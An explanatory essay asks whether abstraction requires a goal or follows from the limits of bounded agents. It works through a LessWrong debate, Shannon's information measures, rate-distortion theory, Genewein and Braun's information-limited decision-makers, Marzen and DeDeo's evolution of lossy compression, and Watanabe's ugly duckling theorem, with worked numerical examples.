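# Does abstraction require a goal? Abstraction as lossy compression by computationally bounded agents

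## What does it mean to say that abstraction needs a goal?

An abstraction is a description that treats some different states of the world as the same. The word "tree" covers both oaks and pines, a road map leaves out the colour of the houses, and a gas can have the same temperature under an enormous number of different arrangements of its molecules. People, animals and machines all rely on such descriptions because none can keep track of every detail of its surroundings. Writers disagree about what determines which details are kept. Some say it is the purposes of whoever uses the description. Others say it is the user's limited memory and senses, or the structure of the world itself, which might make good descriptions similar whatever their users wanted.

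*No Abstraction Without a Goal*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that abstraction needs a goal, using the example of a military scout. The scout saw bombers in the enemy's hangar and also saw some bluejays. He tells the general how many bombers there are and does not mention the birds. The post generalizes from this example that whenever information is condensed, what is left out matters less to the goal than what is kept.

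1. An abstraction is a function from a space with many dimensions to a space with few, so it has more possible inputs than possible outputs.
2. It therefore has to shed some information.
3. It sheds the useless information and keeps the useful.
4. Information can be useful only where something is pursuing a goal.
5. So there is no abstraction without a goal.

A function with fewer outputs than inputs loses information, as simple counting shows. Most of the difficulty is in step 3, which could be a definition, an observation about the abstractions people encounter, or a standard for good ones. Step 4 sounds like a truism, but how strong a claim it is depends on what "goal" means.

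The idea is much older than the forum. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James wrote that an army commissary, who has to feed the troops, attends to how many pounds a man eats a day, while a general attends to how many miles he marches and a chair-maker to his shape. James thought no property is absolutely essential to a thing. A chemist treats water as H-O-H because that aspect is useful for the chemist's deductions, but water is just as truly something that dissolves sugar. He concluded that "classification and conception are purely teleological weapons of the mind" (teleological means directed at an end). He also thought that a God who drove the whole universe at once could see all of it without emphasis, whereas a human being can do only one thing at a time. On this account, people have to leave things out because they are finite, and their purpose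 determines what they leave out.

### Partitions, bits and bounded agents

Suppose a letter carrier has a letter for one of eight houses, numbered 1 to 8, and each house is equally likely. A *partition* sorts the eight numbers into groups so that every number falls into exactly one group. A carrier who knows only the group cannot tell which of its houses the letter is for. Odd against even is one partition, and low (1–4) against high (5–8) is another. A *refinement* of a partition keeps every distinction that the partition makes and may add more. For example, the partition into pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 refines low/high. Odd/even and low/high make different distinctions, so neither refines the other and neither is more detailed. The debate over goals is mostly about cases like this.

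Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A device with two stable positions stores one *bit*, and N such devices have 2^N possible states and store N bits, so singling out one house in eight takes three bits. *Entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), extends this measure to unequal probabilities. For eight equally likely houses, it is again 3 bits. *Mutual information*, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), is the number of bits by which learning T reduces uncertainty about X. A carrier who learns that the house number is odd still has four possible houses, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so odd/even gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the house. Low/high also gives 1 bit. The two partitions give no information about each other, since odd numbers are as often low as high. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant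 to the engineering problem, so the number of bits doesn't show which of the two a carrier would rather know.

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, keeps everything needed to recover the original byte for byte, while *lossy* compression permanently discards some information. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin gives the example of a phone photograph that would take up about 25 megabytes as a raw bitmap but takes up about 3 as a JPEG. Only lossy compression is abstraction, because it can turn different originals into the same file.

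A *bounded agent*, finally, is one with limited memory, computing time, data or sensing. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes the idea from Herbert Simon, whose "bounded rationality" covers people and machines that cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures and have to settle for one that looks adequate. Ho, Abel and colleagues point out in *The Value of Abstraction* that the resources needed to learn about an environment and plan in it grow exponentially as problems grow, and abstraction keeps those demands manageable.

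### Are the limits enough?

One commenter on *No Abstraction Without a Goal* thought abstraction doesn't need a goal. The commenter described abstraction as a compression algorithm for a computationally bounded agent, and a goal as just one more abstraction, which has to work together with the others to keep the agent's internal map reasonably faithful to the world.

Another participant objected to treating goals as maps. When Kennedy set the goal of putting a man on the moon, he was not representing something that was already true, so the goal was not a compression of anything. That seems right. An agent may well store its goal in a compressed form, but the goal should not be judged by how accurately it represents the world.

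The main reply accepted that abstraction is compression and focused on the word "lossy". Abstractions like "tree" and "bird" drop nearly everything, and whoever compresses that heavily has to ask which information they value. For example, a digital image might store each of three colour intensities in 8 bits. Rounding every intensity down to the nearest even number saves 3 bits per pixel, and people hardly notice because they do not care about the last bit. Similarly, Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, began with a table rating how bad it is to reproduce each letter as each other letter. He needed that table to say how many bits a source requires when some error is tolerable. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) says that "compression is never innocent", since to compress is to decide which distortions are acceptable.

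This reply has a gap, though, because somebody must supply the table of costs, but the table need not record what anybody *wants*. Conklin describes lossy compression as keeping only the information that a goal needs, and illustrates it with MP3 files, which drop frequencies outside human hearing and quiet sounds that louder ones mask. Those sounds are dropped because listeners cannot hear them, not because listeners decided they had no use for them. An MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the recording. That loss could matter to a dog, and the dog's hearing would explain why at least as well as its values would.

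Another comment on the image example offered a different explanation: more physical processes preserve the high-order bits, which carry the large differences in brightness, than the low-order bits. Two photographs of the same thing agree in their high-order bits more often than in their low-order ones, and so do two pieces of fabric from the same dye vat. An agent could in principle care only about the low-order bits, and might then find abstractions that people would not, but the commenter thought that it would be a really weird agent. This explanation relies mainly on regularities in the world rather than on the viewer's limits or wants.

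Someone defending the post might also argue that the phrase "bounded agent" already implies a goal, since *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes an agent as pursuing one. But the opponent's case doesn't need an agent. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) constructs an abstraction from an observer's limits alone, without using a reward. The world's true state is hidden, and the observer receives only observations. Nixon takes all the controllers (simple rules for acting and remembering) that have at most *m* internal memory states and run for *T* steps. Two histories of observations belong to the same group if every controller in that family, whatever it did next, would face the same odds of future observations after either one. Nixon proves that the resulting partition is unique and is the smallest one that preserves everything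 those controllers could detect.

This is a counterexample to the idea that only a goal can determine which histories to merge, but it is more limited than it may seem. The partition merges only histories that no controller in the family could tell apart, so it keeps the most detail that an observer of that size can use. An agent may well have to give up some of *that* detail, because the partition serves the whole family, while the agent runs a single controller whose *m* memory states may force it to merge histories that the partition keeps separate. The partition doesn't determine which controller the agent runs or which of the remaining detail it should give up.

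Prediction offers another way to explain abstraction without goals. In John Wentworth's account, everyday abstraction summarises the information in some chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". His *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that a wide range of minds converge on about the same concepts. The post tries to answer this in advance by treating a coarse model of distant things as itself a subgoal, one that many of the organisms favoured by natural selection share. An unpersuaded commenter returned to the scout example, arguing that a forecaster with no stake in the war would count the bombers too, because their number helps to predict who will control the land and how much of what stands on it will survive, while bluejays predict next to nothing. The reply was that this forecaster evidently cares who owns the land. The commenter responded that ownership influences a great many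 other distant variables. The exchange stopped there, and it could hardly have gone further without some way of counting variables, since an ornithologist could presumably list as many facts about nests as a strategist could about borders.

### Four things that "goal" can mean

A good part of this disagreement comes from people using one word for different things.

The general knows that he wants to win the war. A goal in this sense is an *aim*, a state of affairs that the agent holds in mind and acts to bring about. The thesis that abstraction needs a goal of this kind is strong, and it looks false as a claim about all abstraction. Giant clams, in one of Conklin's examples, sort the visual world into movement and no movement, and slam shut when a predator swims by, but it is implausible that they represent an aim. A more careful version of the thesis covers only purposeful behaviour. In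 reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, an agent is ordinarily given a description of the possible states of the world and, separately, a reward function that evaluates them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes instead that the two emerge together from the agent's goal, so that the agent never has a description of the world that is independent of its goal. This is a bold hypothesis about how such agents come to see their world, and it needs its own evidence because the argument from the scout does not establish it.

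A goal can also be a *score*, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or errors, and nobody needs to have it in mind. Another forum post, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, gives an example using the numbers 1 to 8. With no information, the best guess is 4.5 and the expected squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is low or high reduces it to 1.25, though each provides exactly one bit. The ranking reverses under a different score. If these are house numbers, the odd houses are on the left of the street, and the carrier only has to choose a side, then odd/even removes all the doubt and low/high removes none. The score may be entirely outside the agent. In Conklin's account of language models, the training procedure rewards correct prediction of the next piece of text, and this determines which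 information is worth keeping. In this sense the thesis is very weak, because for any partition there is some score that favours it.

A "goal" can also mean a *selection pressure*. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and evolution can explain these three categories without assuming that any monkey aims at fitness. The post uses this sense when it discusses the abstractions that organisms had to evolve. One commenter doubted that selection processes have goals, and a reply defending the post conceded that "goal" is not the best word for what they move towards. Without the word, the post still makes a reasonable empirical claim, that evolved creatures lose the sensory information that had little bearing on their ancestors' fitness. That claim could be false for a given species, and it explains little about the concept of a prime number.

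The commenter who spoke of the fidelity of the map also had a standard, accuracy. If accuracy counts as a goal, the commenter and the post disagree only about a word. If it does not, the thesis becomes the more interesting claim that wanting a true map is not enough, and that an agent needs some further wish to determine which parts to get right. The eight houses lend this some support. A person who cares only about naming the exact number gains as much from odd/even as from low/high, since either one raises the chance of a correct guess from one in eight to one in four. Squared error is lower with low/high, but only because it counts a near miss as better than a far one, and whether a near miss is any good depends on what the number is for.

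A change in what an agent cares about need not change the abstraction that suits it. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* lets an agent's values determine what a model should predict well, but does not let the agent prefer one model over another for its own sake. Its example is a conveyor belt with two common kinds of object, "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and full of vanadium, and "rubes", which are none of these. Knowing an object's natural category cuts the expected squared error about it from 13.63 to 1.38, while knowing its place in a gerrymandered category cuts the error only to 4.12. An agent with no interest in colour would leave blueness out of the score, but the natural category would still be better, cutting the error from 6.94 to 0.69, compared with 1.81 for the gerrymandered one. These are two scores on one invented data set with the clusters built in, so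 they are weak evidence about goals in general.

### Is the thesis a tautology?

Several commenters suspected that the thesis is true only because "goal" can mean whatever the abstraction serves. In one example, the scout returns with a report on birds and ants, or, in a variant from the same thread, with a poem about nature. Someone defending the post accepted the poem as an abstraction and inferred that the scout's goals are not well aligned with the general's. Another person proposed that the scout's goal was to provide a list of wildlife, and another noted that wildlife might matter to the war because an army whose supply train is late can hunt. If goals can be assigned this freely, no report a scout could bring back would count against the thesis.

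The letter carrier's street shows how easily a goal can be found for any partition. There are 35 ways to split the eight houses into two groups of four, and learning a house's group always provides exactly one bit. One partition puts houses 1, 4, 6 and 7 in one group and 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the other. Both groups average 4.5, so a person who learns the group still has an expected squared error of 5.25, the same as before, and is no better at judging how far to walk. But if there is a prize for naming which of these two groups the house is in, this partition becomes the best of the 35. A similar prize could be offered for any other partition, so the claim that every abstraction serves some possible goal is true but uninformative.

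Arguing about whether abstraction needs a goal is productive only if we separate three questions: whether an abstraction can exist without a goal, whether an agent can acquire it without one, and whether it can be useful without one.

An abstraction can certainly exist without a goal. A commenter remarked that it is easy to construct a lossy map from high-dimensional data to low-dimensional data, and that its usefulness is a different issue. Tossing a coin for each house would produce one. A reply defending the claim that abstraction needs a goal said that most such maps are useless "to you", since one person's goals occupy a small part of the space of possible goals. It also insisted that all condensation of information is abstraction, even without a purpose. But then the claim is false as stated, because the coin-toss partition is an abstraction and nobody chose it to serve a goal. The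 thread had asked for an abstraction in something that no process had optimised, and the mud at the bottom of a lake looks like a fair candidate. The thickness of a year's layer depends on the weather, and many different sequences of days would have left the same thickness. One could answer that the mud becomes an abstraction only when a geologist reads it, but that makes the claim a tautology again by including the user in the definition.

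The argument is stronger when it concerns how an agent selects an abstraction. The eight houses have 4,140 partitions in all, so if an agent consistently uses one of them, we need to explain why. As one commenter noted, choosing an abstraction implies a goal, but using it does not. A private can count bombers on orders without caring who wins. Still, a goal is only one possible explanation. A person who cannot tell red from green groups ripe berries with unripe ones without ever deciding to, and the high-order bits of a photograph are prominent largely because of physics. Another commenter added that the reasoning is hardly specific to abstraction, since any improbable arrangement of information in an optimised thing is a sign of whatever optimised it. The defence eventually took a more modest form, in which an abstraction in use is evidence about its user's goals. That is much weaker than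 saying that no abstraction can exist without a goal.

Usefulness does require a goal, as the post says, because "useful" means useful for something. To show what goal could need trees in general rather than a particular tree, the defence gave the example of someone who escapes a charging rhino by climbing the nearest tree. Any tree will do, which is exactly when treating them all as the same is useful. This also requires that things that look like trees tend to be climbable. James noted that one could imagine a world whose properties combined at random, so that the presence of one was never a sign of another. In such a world, picking out the property that suits one's purpose would not let one infer any others. A testable version of the thesis would name the goal first and then predict, before anyone looked, which distinctions the runner keeps (climbable or not) and which the runner drops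 (oak or pine). It would be wrong if the runner turned out to have noticed which trees were oaks.

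## Why must a bounded agent discard information, and how much?

A row of 40 on/off switches has 2^40 possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion. An agent whose memory amounts to 30 switches has about 1.1 billion memory states, so whatever encoding it uses, each state must stand for 1,024 settings on average. Every switch added to the row doubles that number. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2015) apply the same count to neurons. Because *n* neurons have 2^n joint states, together they can pass on at most *n* bits about the surroundings at each time step.

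That count determines how much information the agent must discard. The agent's limits may also determine which switches it forgets, depending on what kind they are.

### What each limit takes away

An imprecise sensor determines which distinctions the agent loses. A thermometer marked in whole degrees gives the same reading for 20.1 and 20.3, and no later calculation can separate them. Limited memory restricts only the number of internal states, so the agent has more choice about which distinctions to keep. The agent with 30 switches of memory could copy 30 of the 40 switches exactly and ignore the other ten. It could also use six switches to record how many of the 40 are on, leaving 24 for something else.

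Channel capacity is the average number of bits per message that a channel can carry, say from the eye to the parts of the brain that choose an action. *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient* gives the example of a source with four messages, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Their entropy is 1.76 bits, so a channel that carries 1.76 bits per message can transmit the source with negligible error. Labels of equal length would take two bits per message, but fewer are needed on average because common messages get shorter codes. Below 1.76 bits, different messages have to share a signal, and the receiver sometimes has to guess which one was sent.

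An agent with too little computing time may keep all its information and still be unable to draw the conclusions that follow from it. The product of two large primes determines its factors, but a person who knows the product may not live long enough to find them. That person must do without the factors and any distinction that depends on them. Too little data, by contrast, can keep an agent from learning which details are worth tracking. Someone who has seen only three mushrooms cannot know that a ring on the stem marks the poisonous ones, however sharp their eyes and memory are, so they have no reason to keep track of rings.

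Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, represent all of these limits by a cap on mutual information. They note that small samples and noisy signals impose such a cap however much computing power is available. This representation is convenient, but as *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) reports, the economist Christopher Sims pointed out that an information-theoretic cost does not explain where the cost comes from, which may bother a psychologist more than an economist.

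The origin of the limit matters a good deal, though, for whether abstraction requires a goal. *Introduction to Rational Inattention* (Matějka, 2018) distinguishes an agent that receives a noisy signal of a fixed form from an agent that chooses the form of its own noise. The agent with the whole-degree thermometer is the first kind, and its hardware completely explains its abstraction. Rational inattention, the theory that Sims started in economics, is about the second kind. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) describes people who can digest little of the information around them, so what they know depends largely on what they decide to pay attention to. For them, the limit sets only how much information they can take in.

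### The rate-distortion function

How small can the budget be? That depends on how much error the agent can put up with. Let X be the original, Z the description that the agent uses in its place, and d(x,z) the penalty for using z when the truth is x. An encoding is a table of probabilities p(z|x), which say how often the agent describes x as z. The *rate-distortion function* is

R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encodings p(z|x) whose average penalty E[d(X,Z)] is at most D.

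R(D) is the smallest number of bits about the original that a description can keep while its average penalty stays within D. One can also look for the smallest average penalty at a given rate, as *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) does for agents that can handle only a limited number of bits. The curve never rises as D increases, and it is convex, so an agent starting from perfect accuracy loses little accuracy when it discards its first bits and more with each further one. *Optimal forgetting* applies this to human memory and concludes that the best encoding depends on how much storage is available.

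Suppose the letter carrier from the previous section receives a penalty of 1 for any wrong house and 0 for the right one. For N equally likely states with equal penalties, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = log₂N − H_b(D) − D·log₂(N−1), where H_b(D) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability D. Perfect delivery to eight houses requires 3 bits. If the carrier may misdeliver one letter in ten, 2.25 bits are enough, which is a quarter less.

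At an error rate of one half, the requirement falls to 0.60 bits. Telling the carrier which *pair* of houses the letter is for also leads to the wrong door half the time, but it takes 2 bits. The extra bits rule out six houses for certain, which doesn't improve this carrier's score. The 0.60-bit encoding names the right house half the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random, so the optimal encoding need not partition the houses into groups. The 0.60 bits is also a lower bound that encodings approach only by handling long runs of letters together, and a carrier who deals with one letter at a time will generally need more.

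The same function covers limited data if X is the environment, about which the agent is uncertain. Arumugam and colleagues point out that identifying the environment exactly requires as many bits as there are in the agent's initial uncertainty, which may be far too many to learn. An agent can instead aim to learn a simplified environment that leaves out features with little bearing on its performance. They report a bound on the total reward that such an agent loses over K episodes of learning. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the product of K and the number of bits to be learned, and another grows with K times the square root of D. A crude model is therefore a good target when the agent has few episodes, but it becomes a worse one as K grows because the loss from its crudeness recurs in every episode.

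### Putting a price on information

In all of this the penalty table came from outside. Genewein and Braun replace it with a utility function, and they treat the whole decision-maker as a channel that turns observations into actions. Call the observation y and the action a. The agent has a habit p₀(a), the mix of actions it would produce without looking, and departing from the habit is costly. After seeing y, the agent chooses p(a|y) to maximise

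Σ_a p(a|y)·U(a,y) − (1/β)·Σ_a p(a|y)·ln[p(a|y)/p₀(a)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets the trade-off between the two. When β is large, the agent incurs little penalty for changing its behaviour.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another doesn't help, so U(a,y) − (1/β)·(ln[p(a|y)/p₀(a)] + 1) must be the same for every action in use. Therefore p(a|y) is proportional to p₀(a)·e^(βU(a,y)). The agent starts from its habit, p₀, and shifts probability towards actions with higher utility given y.

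The next step is to find the best habit. Averaged over observations, the departure from the habit equals I(A;Y), the mutual information between action and observation, plus the divergence between the agent's average behaviour p(a) and the habit p₀(a). That last part vanishes when the habit *is* the average behaviour. So an agent with the best habit maximises

E[U(a,y)] − (1/β)·I(A;Y),

which is the rate-distortion problem with utility in place of a penalty. Two equations describe the solution:

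p(a|y) = p(a)·e^(βU(a,y)) / Z(y), where Z(y) = Σ_a p(a)·e^(βU(a,y))

p(a) = Σ_y p(y)·p(a|y)

Each equation needs the other's answer. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gets round this by alternating between them.

1. Start with any habit p(a) that gives every action some probability.
2. Use the first equation to compute the response p(a|y) to each observation.
3. Average those responses with the second equation to get a new habit.
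4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

When β is very large, the agent picks the best action for each observation. As β approaches zero, it takes the same action whatever it observes, which Genewein and Braun call the maximal abstraction. That action is still the one with the highest average utility.

### Two tasks and a compromise

Their first example has two equally likely tasks, and the agent can see which one it faces. Each of two specialist actions is worth 1 in its own task and 0 in the other. A compromise action is worth 0.7 in both tasks, and a fourth action is worth 0 in both. The algorithm always chooses the right specialist at β = 100 and always chooses the compromise at β = 1.

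One can find the switching point by hand. Write T for 1/β, the price of information in units of utility per nat (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), and start from equal probabilities. Because the tasks mirror each other, Z is the same in both. Each round of the algorithm then multiplies the probability of the compromise by e^(0.7/T)/Z, and that of each specialist by (e^(1/T)+1)/(2Z), the average of its good task and its bad one. The compromise therefore gains ground in every round if e^(0.7/T) is larger than (e^(1/T)+1)/2. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T, the condition is

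T·ln((e^(1/T)+1)/2) < 0.7.

The left side is the best the agent can do with the specialists alone, after subtracting the penalty for the information they need. The compromise needs no information, so its value is 0.7 with no penalty.

| Price T | Specialists, net of information | Compromise | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.717 | 0.7 | specialists |
| 0.55 | 0.7015 | 0.7 | specialists, barely |
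| 0.56 | 0.6986 | 0.7 | compromise |
| 1.00 | 0.620 | 0.7 | compromise |

The two sides are equal at T ≈ 0.555, which agrees with the transition Genewein and Braun report at about 0.55. They also found that the entropy of the habit peaks there at 1.585 bits, the value for three equally likely actions. The hand calculation explains the peak, because at this T no action's probability grows relative to the others, so an algorithm that starts with equal probabilities keeps them equal.

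An agent that always chose the right specialist would need a full bit of information, and would stop distinguishing between the tasks at T ≈ 0.43. The optimal agent keeps distinguishing between them beyond that point by tolerating some errors. Its choices gradually become less accurate until, just before the switch, it picks the right specialist 86% of the time using only 0.41 bits. At the switch, its information use drops abruptly to zero and it no longer distinguishes between the tasks.

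So in this example scarcity does produce an abstraction, since it was the only thing that changed. The utilities still determined how scarce information had to be for this to happen, and what the agent did afterwards. If the compromise had been worth 0.5 or less, the agent would never have switched to it, because the left side of the condition stays above 0.5 at every level of scarcity. An equally limited agent would have kept choosing between the specialists, and its choice would have depended less and less on the task.

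### Scarcity and irrelevance

Genewein and Braun conclude that abstractions arise from limited capacity, and *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* investigates the same hypothesis. But Genewein and Braun's second example suggests that limited capacity only partly explains abstraction.

The agent now colours cells on a 3×3 grid, which allows 2^9 = 512 patterns. In task 1 it scores a point per coloured cell if at least one row and one column are entirely white, so the best score is 4, which nine patterns reach. In task 2 any pattern with exactly four coloured cells scores 4. There are 126 such patterns, including the nine from task 1. In task 3 a pattern with an even number of coloured cells scores that number, so the best patterns have eight.

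At β = 10, using information carries little penalty, and the agent gets the top score in every task. It responds to tasks 1 and 2 in exactly the same way, using only the nine patterns that are best for both, although 117 others would do equally well in task 2. At β = 0.1, it responds to all three tasks alike. It now fills four cells in task 3 as well, and gets half the score it could.

These mergers have different causes. The agent stops recognising task 3 because its capacity is limited. If the tasks are equally likely, telling task 3 apart without error takes 0.64 nats and raises the average score by 1.33. That gain outweighs a penalty of 0.1 per nat (β = 10) but not a penalty of 10 per nat (β = 0.1). The agent merges tasks 1 and 2 because the same action is best for both, so telling them apart would not raise its score. With more capacity, it would recognise task 3 again but still merge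 tasks 1 and 2.

The agent drops the irrelevant distinction only because using information carries some penalty. With no penalty, it would have no reason to drop the distinction or to keep it, and could use all 126 patterns in task 2 without loss. But even the slightest penalty is enough to remove the distinction, so its disappearance is explained almost entirely by the scores and very little by the size of the limit. If task 2 were changed so that only the other 117 patterns counted, an agent with the same β = 10 would have to tell the two tasks apart.

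### How much capacity does a growing world demand?

Small agents would soon be unable to cope if every new kind of thing in the world required more memory. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in the journal version of *The evolution of lossy compression*, asked how R(D) grows with the number N of equally likely states in an organism's environment. They randomly drew a penalty for mistaking each state for each other state, and they penalized the organism for both its mistakes and its perception. The answer depends on d_min, the penalty for the least harmful mistake.

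An organism that tolerates an average penalty *above* d_min needs a fixed number of bits, however large N becomes. This is because every state has synonyms, other states that the organism can mistake for it at a penalty below D. If these make up a fixed share P of all states, identifying a state to within its synonyms takes about log₂N − log₂(N·P) = log₂(1/P) bits, which doesn't depend on N. For exponentially distributed penalties with no minimum, an organism that accepts 1% of the average penalty of random guessing never needs more than 6.6 bits, and one that accepts 0.1% never needs more than 10. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to web search, where a query doesn't need more keywords as the web grows, because more pages would satisfy the same user.

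Below d_min the picture changes, because no confusion is cheap enough. For large N,

(1 − D/d_min)·log₂N ≤ R(D) ≤ (1 − D/d̄)·log₂N,

where d̄ is the average penalty for a mistake. An organism that wants its average penalty at half of d_min needs at least 9 bits in a world of a million states and 19 in a world of a trillion. They expect evolution to push organisms towards the border between these regimes when the environment gets richer faster than brains get more efficient. Such organisms could just barely make the least important distinctions, and they call this "poised perception".

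These results concern invented environments and come from proofs and from simulations with modest numbers of states. Marzen and DeDeo suggest ways to test poised perception, such as training people on increasingly hard distinctions, but they report no such test. The fixed budget also depends on synonyms accumulating in proportion to N, which need not happen. Marzen and DeDeo give the exception of a state that is a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, where the penalty is squared error. Then R(D) = ½·log₂(σ²/D), where σ² is the variance, and doubling the spread always requires one more bit.

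Even where the result holds, it concerns the size of the budget. A tiger and a lion can share a representation because confusing them does little harm, whereas mistaking a tiger for a bush may be fatal. This difference in harm is specified in the penalty table and can't be derived from the number of neurons. So a goal, in the sense of a score, has been present from the start.

### What the size of the message leaves out

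The figures so far count only the bits in a message, not the computation needed to write and read it. Marzen and DeDeo acknowledge that their organism uses a look-up table and that they neglect the resources needed for processing. Genewein and Braun leave out the computation needed to find the habit p(a), and that computation can be enormous. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm evaluates every action against every observation in each round. For an agent that watches 40 switches, one round takes over a trillion evaluations per action.

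Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, put these costs into the definition of a good abstraction. Someone wants to predict an *observable*, some quantity of interest about a complicated system. Their example is a flock of birds whose centre of mass an observer wants to follow. The full state lists the position and velocity of every bird, which is 6,000 numbers for a thousand birds. An abstraction then has three working parts:

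- π, which compresses the full state into a smaller one;
- φ, which carries the small state forward in time;
- ρ, which turns the small state into a prediction of the observable.

For the flock, the small state might hold 15 numbers: the centre of mass, the total momentum and the rough shape of the flock. If those 15 are enough to predict their own future, the observer can forget the individual birds. The best abstraction minimises

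K = κ·(computation cost) + α·(accuracy cost),

where κ and α weight the two. Computation cost includes running φ and ρ over and over, and also the cost of applying π once or of making the measurements that replace it.

Both parts of the sum are necessary. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016), which gives a later account of the framework, points out that if only accuracy counted, the best compression would be no compression. A description that gave every state the same name would be best if only ease of computation counted. Wolpert and colleagues note that such a description counts as good under some earlier criteria, because a constant's future can be predicted perfectly. They attribute this to a failure to ask what a compression is for.

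A short description can also take a lot of computation to use. In another of their examples, a sliding partition separates two bodies of gas in a cylinder, and the partition's position alone is enough to predict both temperatures and both pressures, but only because ρ already contains the starting temperatures, the starting pressures and the dimensions of the cylinder. A model that updates 30 quantities, each of which depends on all 30, needs 900 multiplications per step, while a model with 100 quantities, each depending on only three, needs 300, so the larger model takes less computation. In the extreme case, a single real number with infinitely many digits could encode any number of quantities exactly, but nobody could compute with it.

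Counting these demands makes the agent's limits matter more than a cap on bits does. Two descriptions can keep the same number of bits and predict the observable equally well, but the agent should still prefer the one it can run. That preference comes from its hardware, not its goals. The framework still needs a goal in the weak sense, since the scientist has to specify the observable, the measure of accuracy and the importance of each future moment before optimising. The same flock would need a different description if the observer wanted to know which bird was about to leave it.

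Finding the best description is itself a computation. Wolpert and colleagues expect the optimum of K to be intractable in many cases and formally uncomputable in some. They recommend shortcuts, such as fixing the size of the small state in advance or searching only among compressions of a simple mathematical form. An agent that takes such shortcuts finds the best abstraction only among those it searched, so two agents with the same goal and the same memory could still form different abstractions because they searched different candidates.

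## Can compression alone decide which details to drop?

The organisms and decision-makers in the previous section all had a table of penalties or utilities. If abstraction is nothing more than compression by a small agent, the size limit must determine which details the agent drops without such a table. The scout example in *No Abstraction Without a Goal* is small enough to check completely.

Suppose there is an even chance that the hangar holds bombers and, independently, an even chance that there are bluejays. The four possible situations are equally likely, so identifying one takes two bits, but the scout may send only one. The general then guesses about both, with a penalty of 10 for being wrong about the bombers and 1 for being wrong about the bluejays. If the scout reports whether there are bombers, the general has to guess about the bluejays, and the average penalty is 0.5, compared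 with 5 if the scout reports on the bluejays instead. There are only seven ways to sort four situations into two groups, and four of them single out one situation, so a short table covers every possible message.

| Question the message answers | Bits | Loss if bombers cost 10, bluejays 1 | Loss if bombers cost 1, bluejays 10 | Loss if both cost 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are there bombers? | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
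| Are there bluejays? | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is it both or neither? | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Is it one particular situation (say, both)? | 0.81 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.5 |

Reversing the penalties reverses the choice, and equal penalties leave a tie. The bits in each row stay the same, so they can't explain why the best message changes. A message with more bits can also be worse. "Both or neither" carries a full bit and helps with neither guess, while singling out one situation carries less and does better under all three sets of penalties. Adding randomness to the message wouldn't help either. *Natural Abstraction*, a forum post about when different utility functions favour keeping the same information, notes that for any utility function and any noisy encoding, there is a plain partition, no larger, that does at least as well.

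Counting bits doesn't settle which detail to drop, even when the odds are less even. Suppose the bombers are there only one day in a hundred. Reporting on them now carries 0.08 bits, while reporting on the bluejays still carries a full bit, so a scout who follows a rule to send as many bits as possible will report the birds. If the penalty for missing the bombers is 10, that happens to be right, because a general who always guesses "no bombers" loses only 0.1 on average. But if the penalty is more than 50, the scout should report the bombers, and under the rule he would still report the birds. The right choice depends on the odds and the penalties together.

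### The ugly duckling

The obvious measure of likeness can't tell an agent which things to group, so it can't replace judging how much each error matters. That measure counts the properties two things share, and the philosopher and physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that the count is the same for every pair of distinct things if all possible properties are included.

Suppose the objects are the scout's four situations. A *predicate* is anything that can be true or false of an object, and two predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one. Specifying a predicate means answering yes or no for each of the four objects, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. If a predicate is true of two particular objects, the answers for those two must be yes and the other two answers can be either, so any two objects share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. With *n* objects, any two share 2^(n−2).

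For example, "both" and "bombers only" share four predicates: there are bombers; there are bombers or bluejays; there are no bluejays without bombers; and the predicate true of everything. "Both" and "neither" also share four: there are both or neither; there are no bluejays without bombers; there are no bombers without bluejays; and the predicate true of everything.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson (2022) turns the count into a degree of resemblance by dividing the number of properties two objects share by the number that at least one of them has. Four properties belong to both objects, four to only the first and four to only the second, so the degree is always 4/12, or one third. A raven then resembles a writing desk as much as a magpie. Watanabe named the theorem after Andersen's story because it would make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar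 as two swans.

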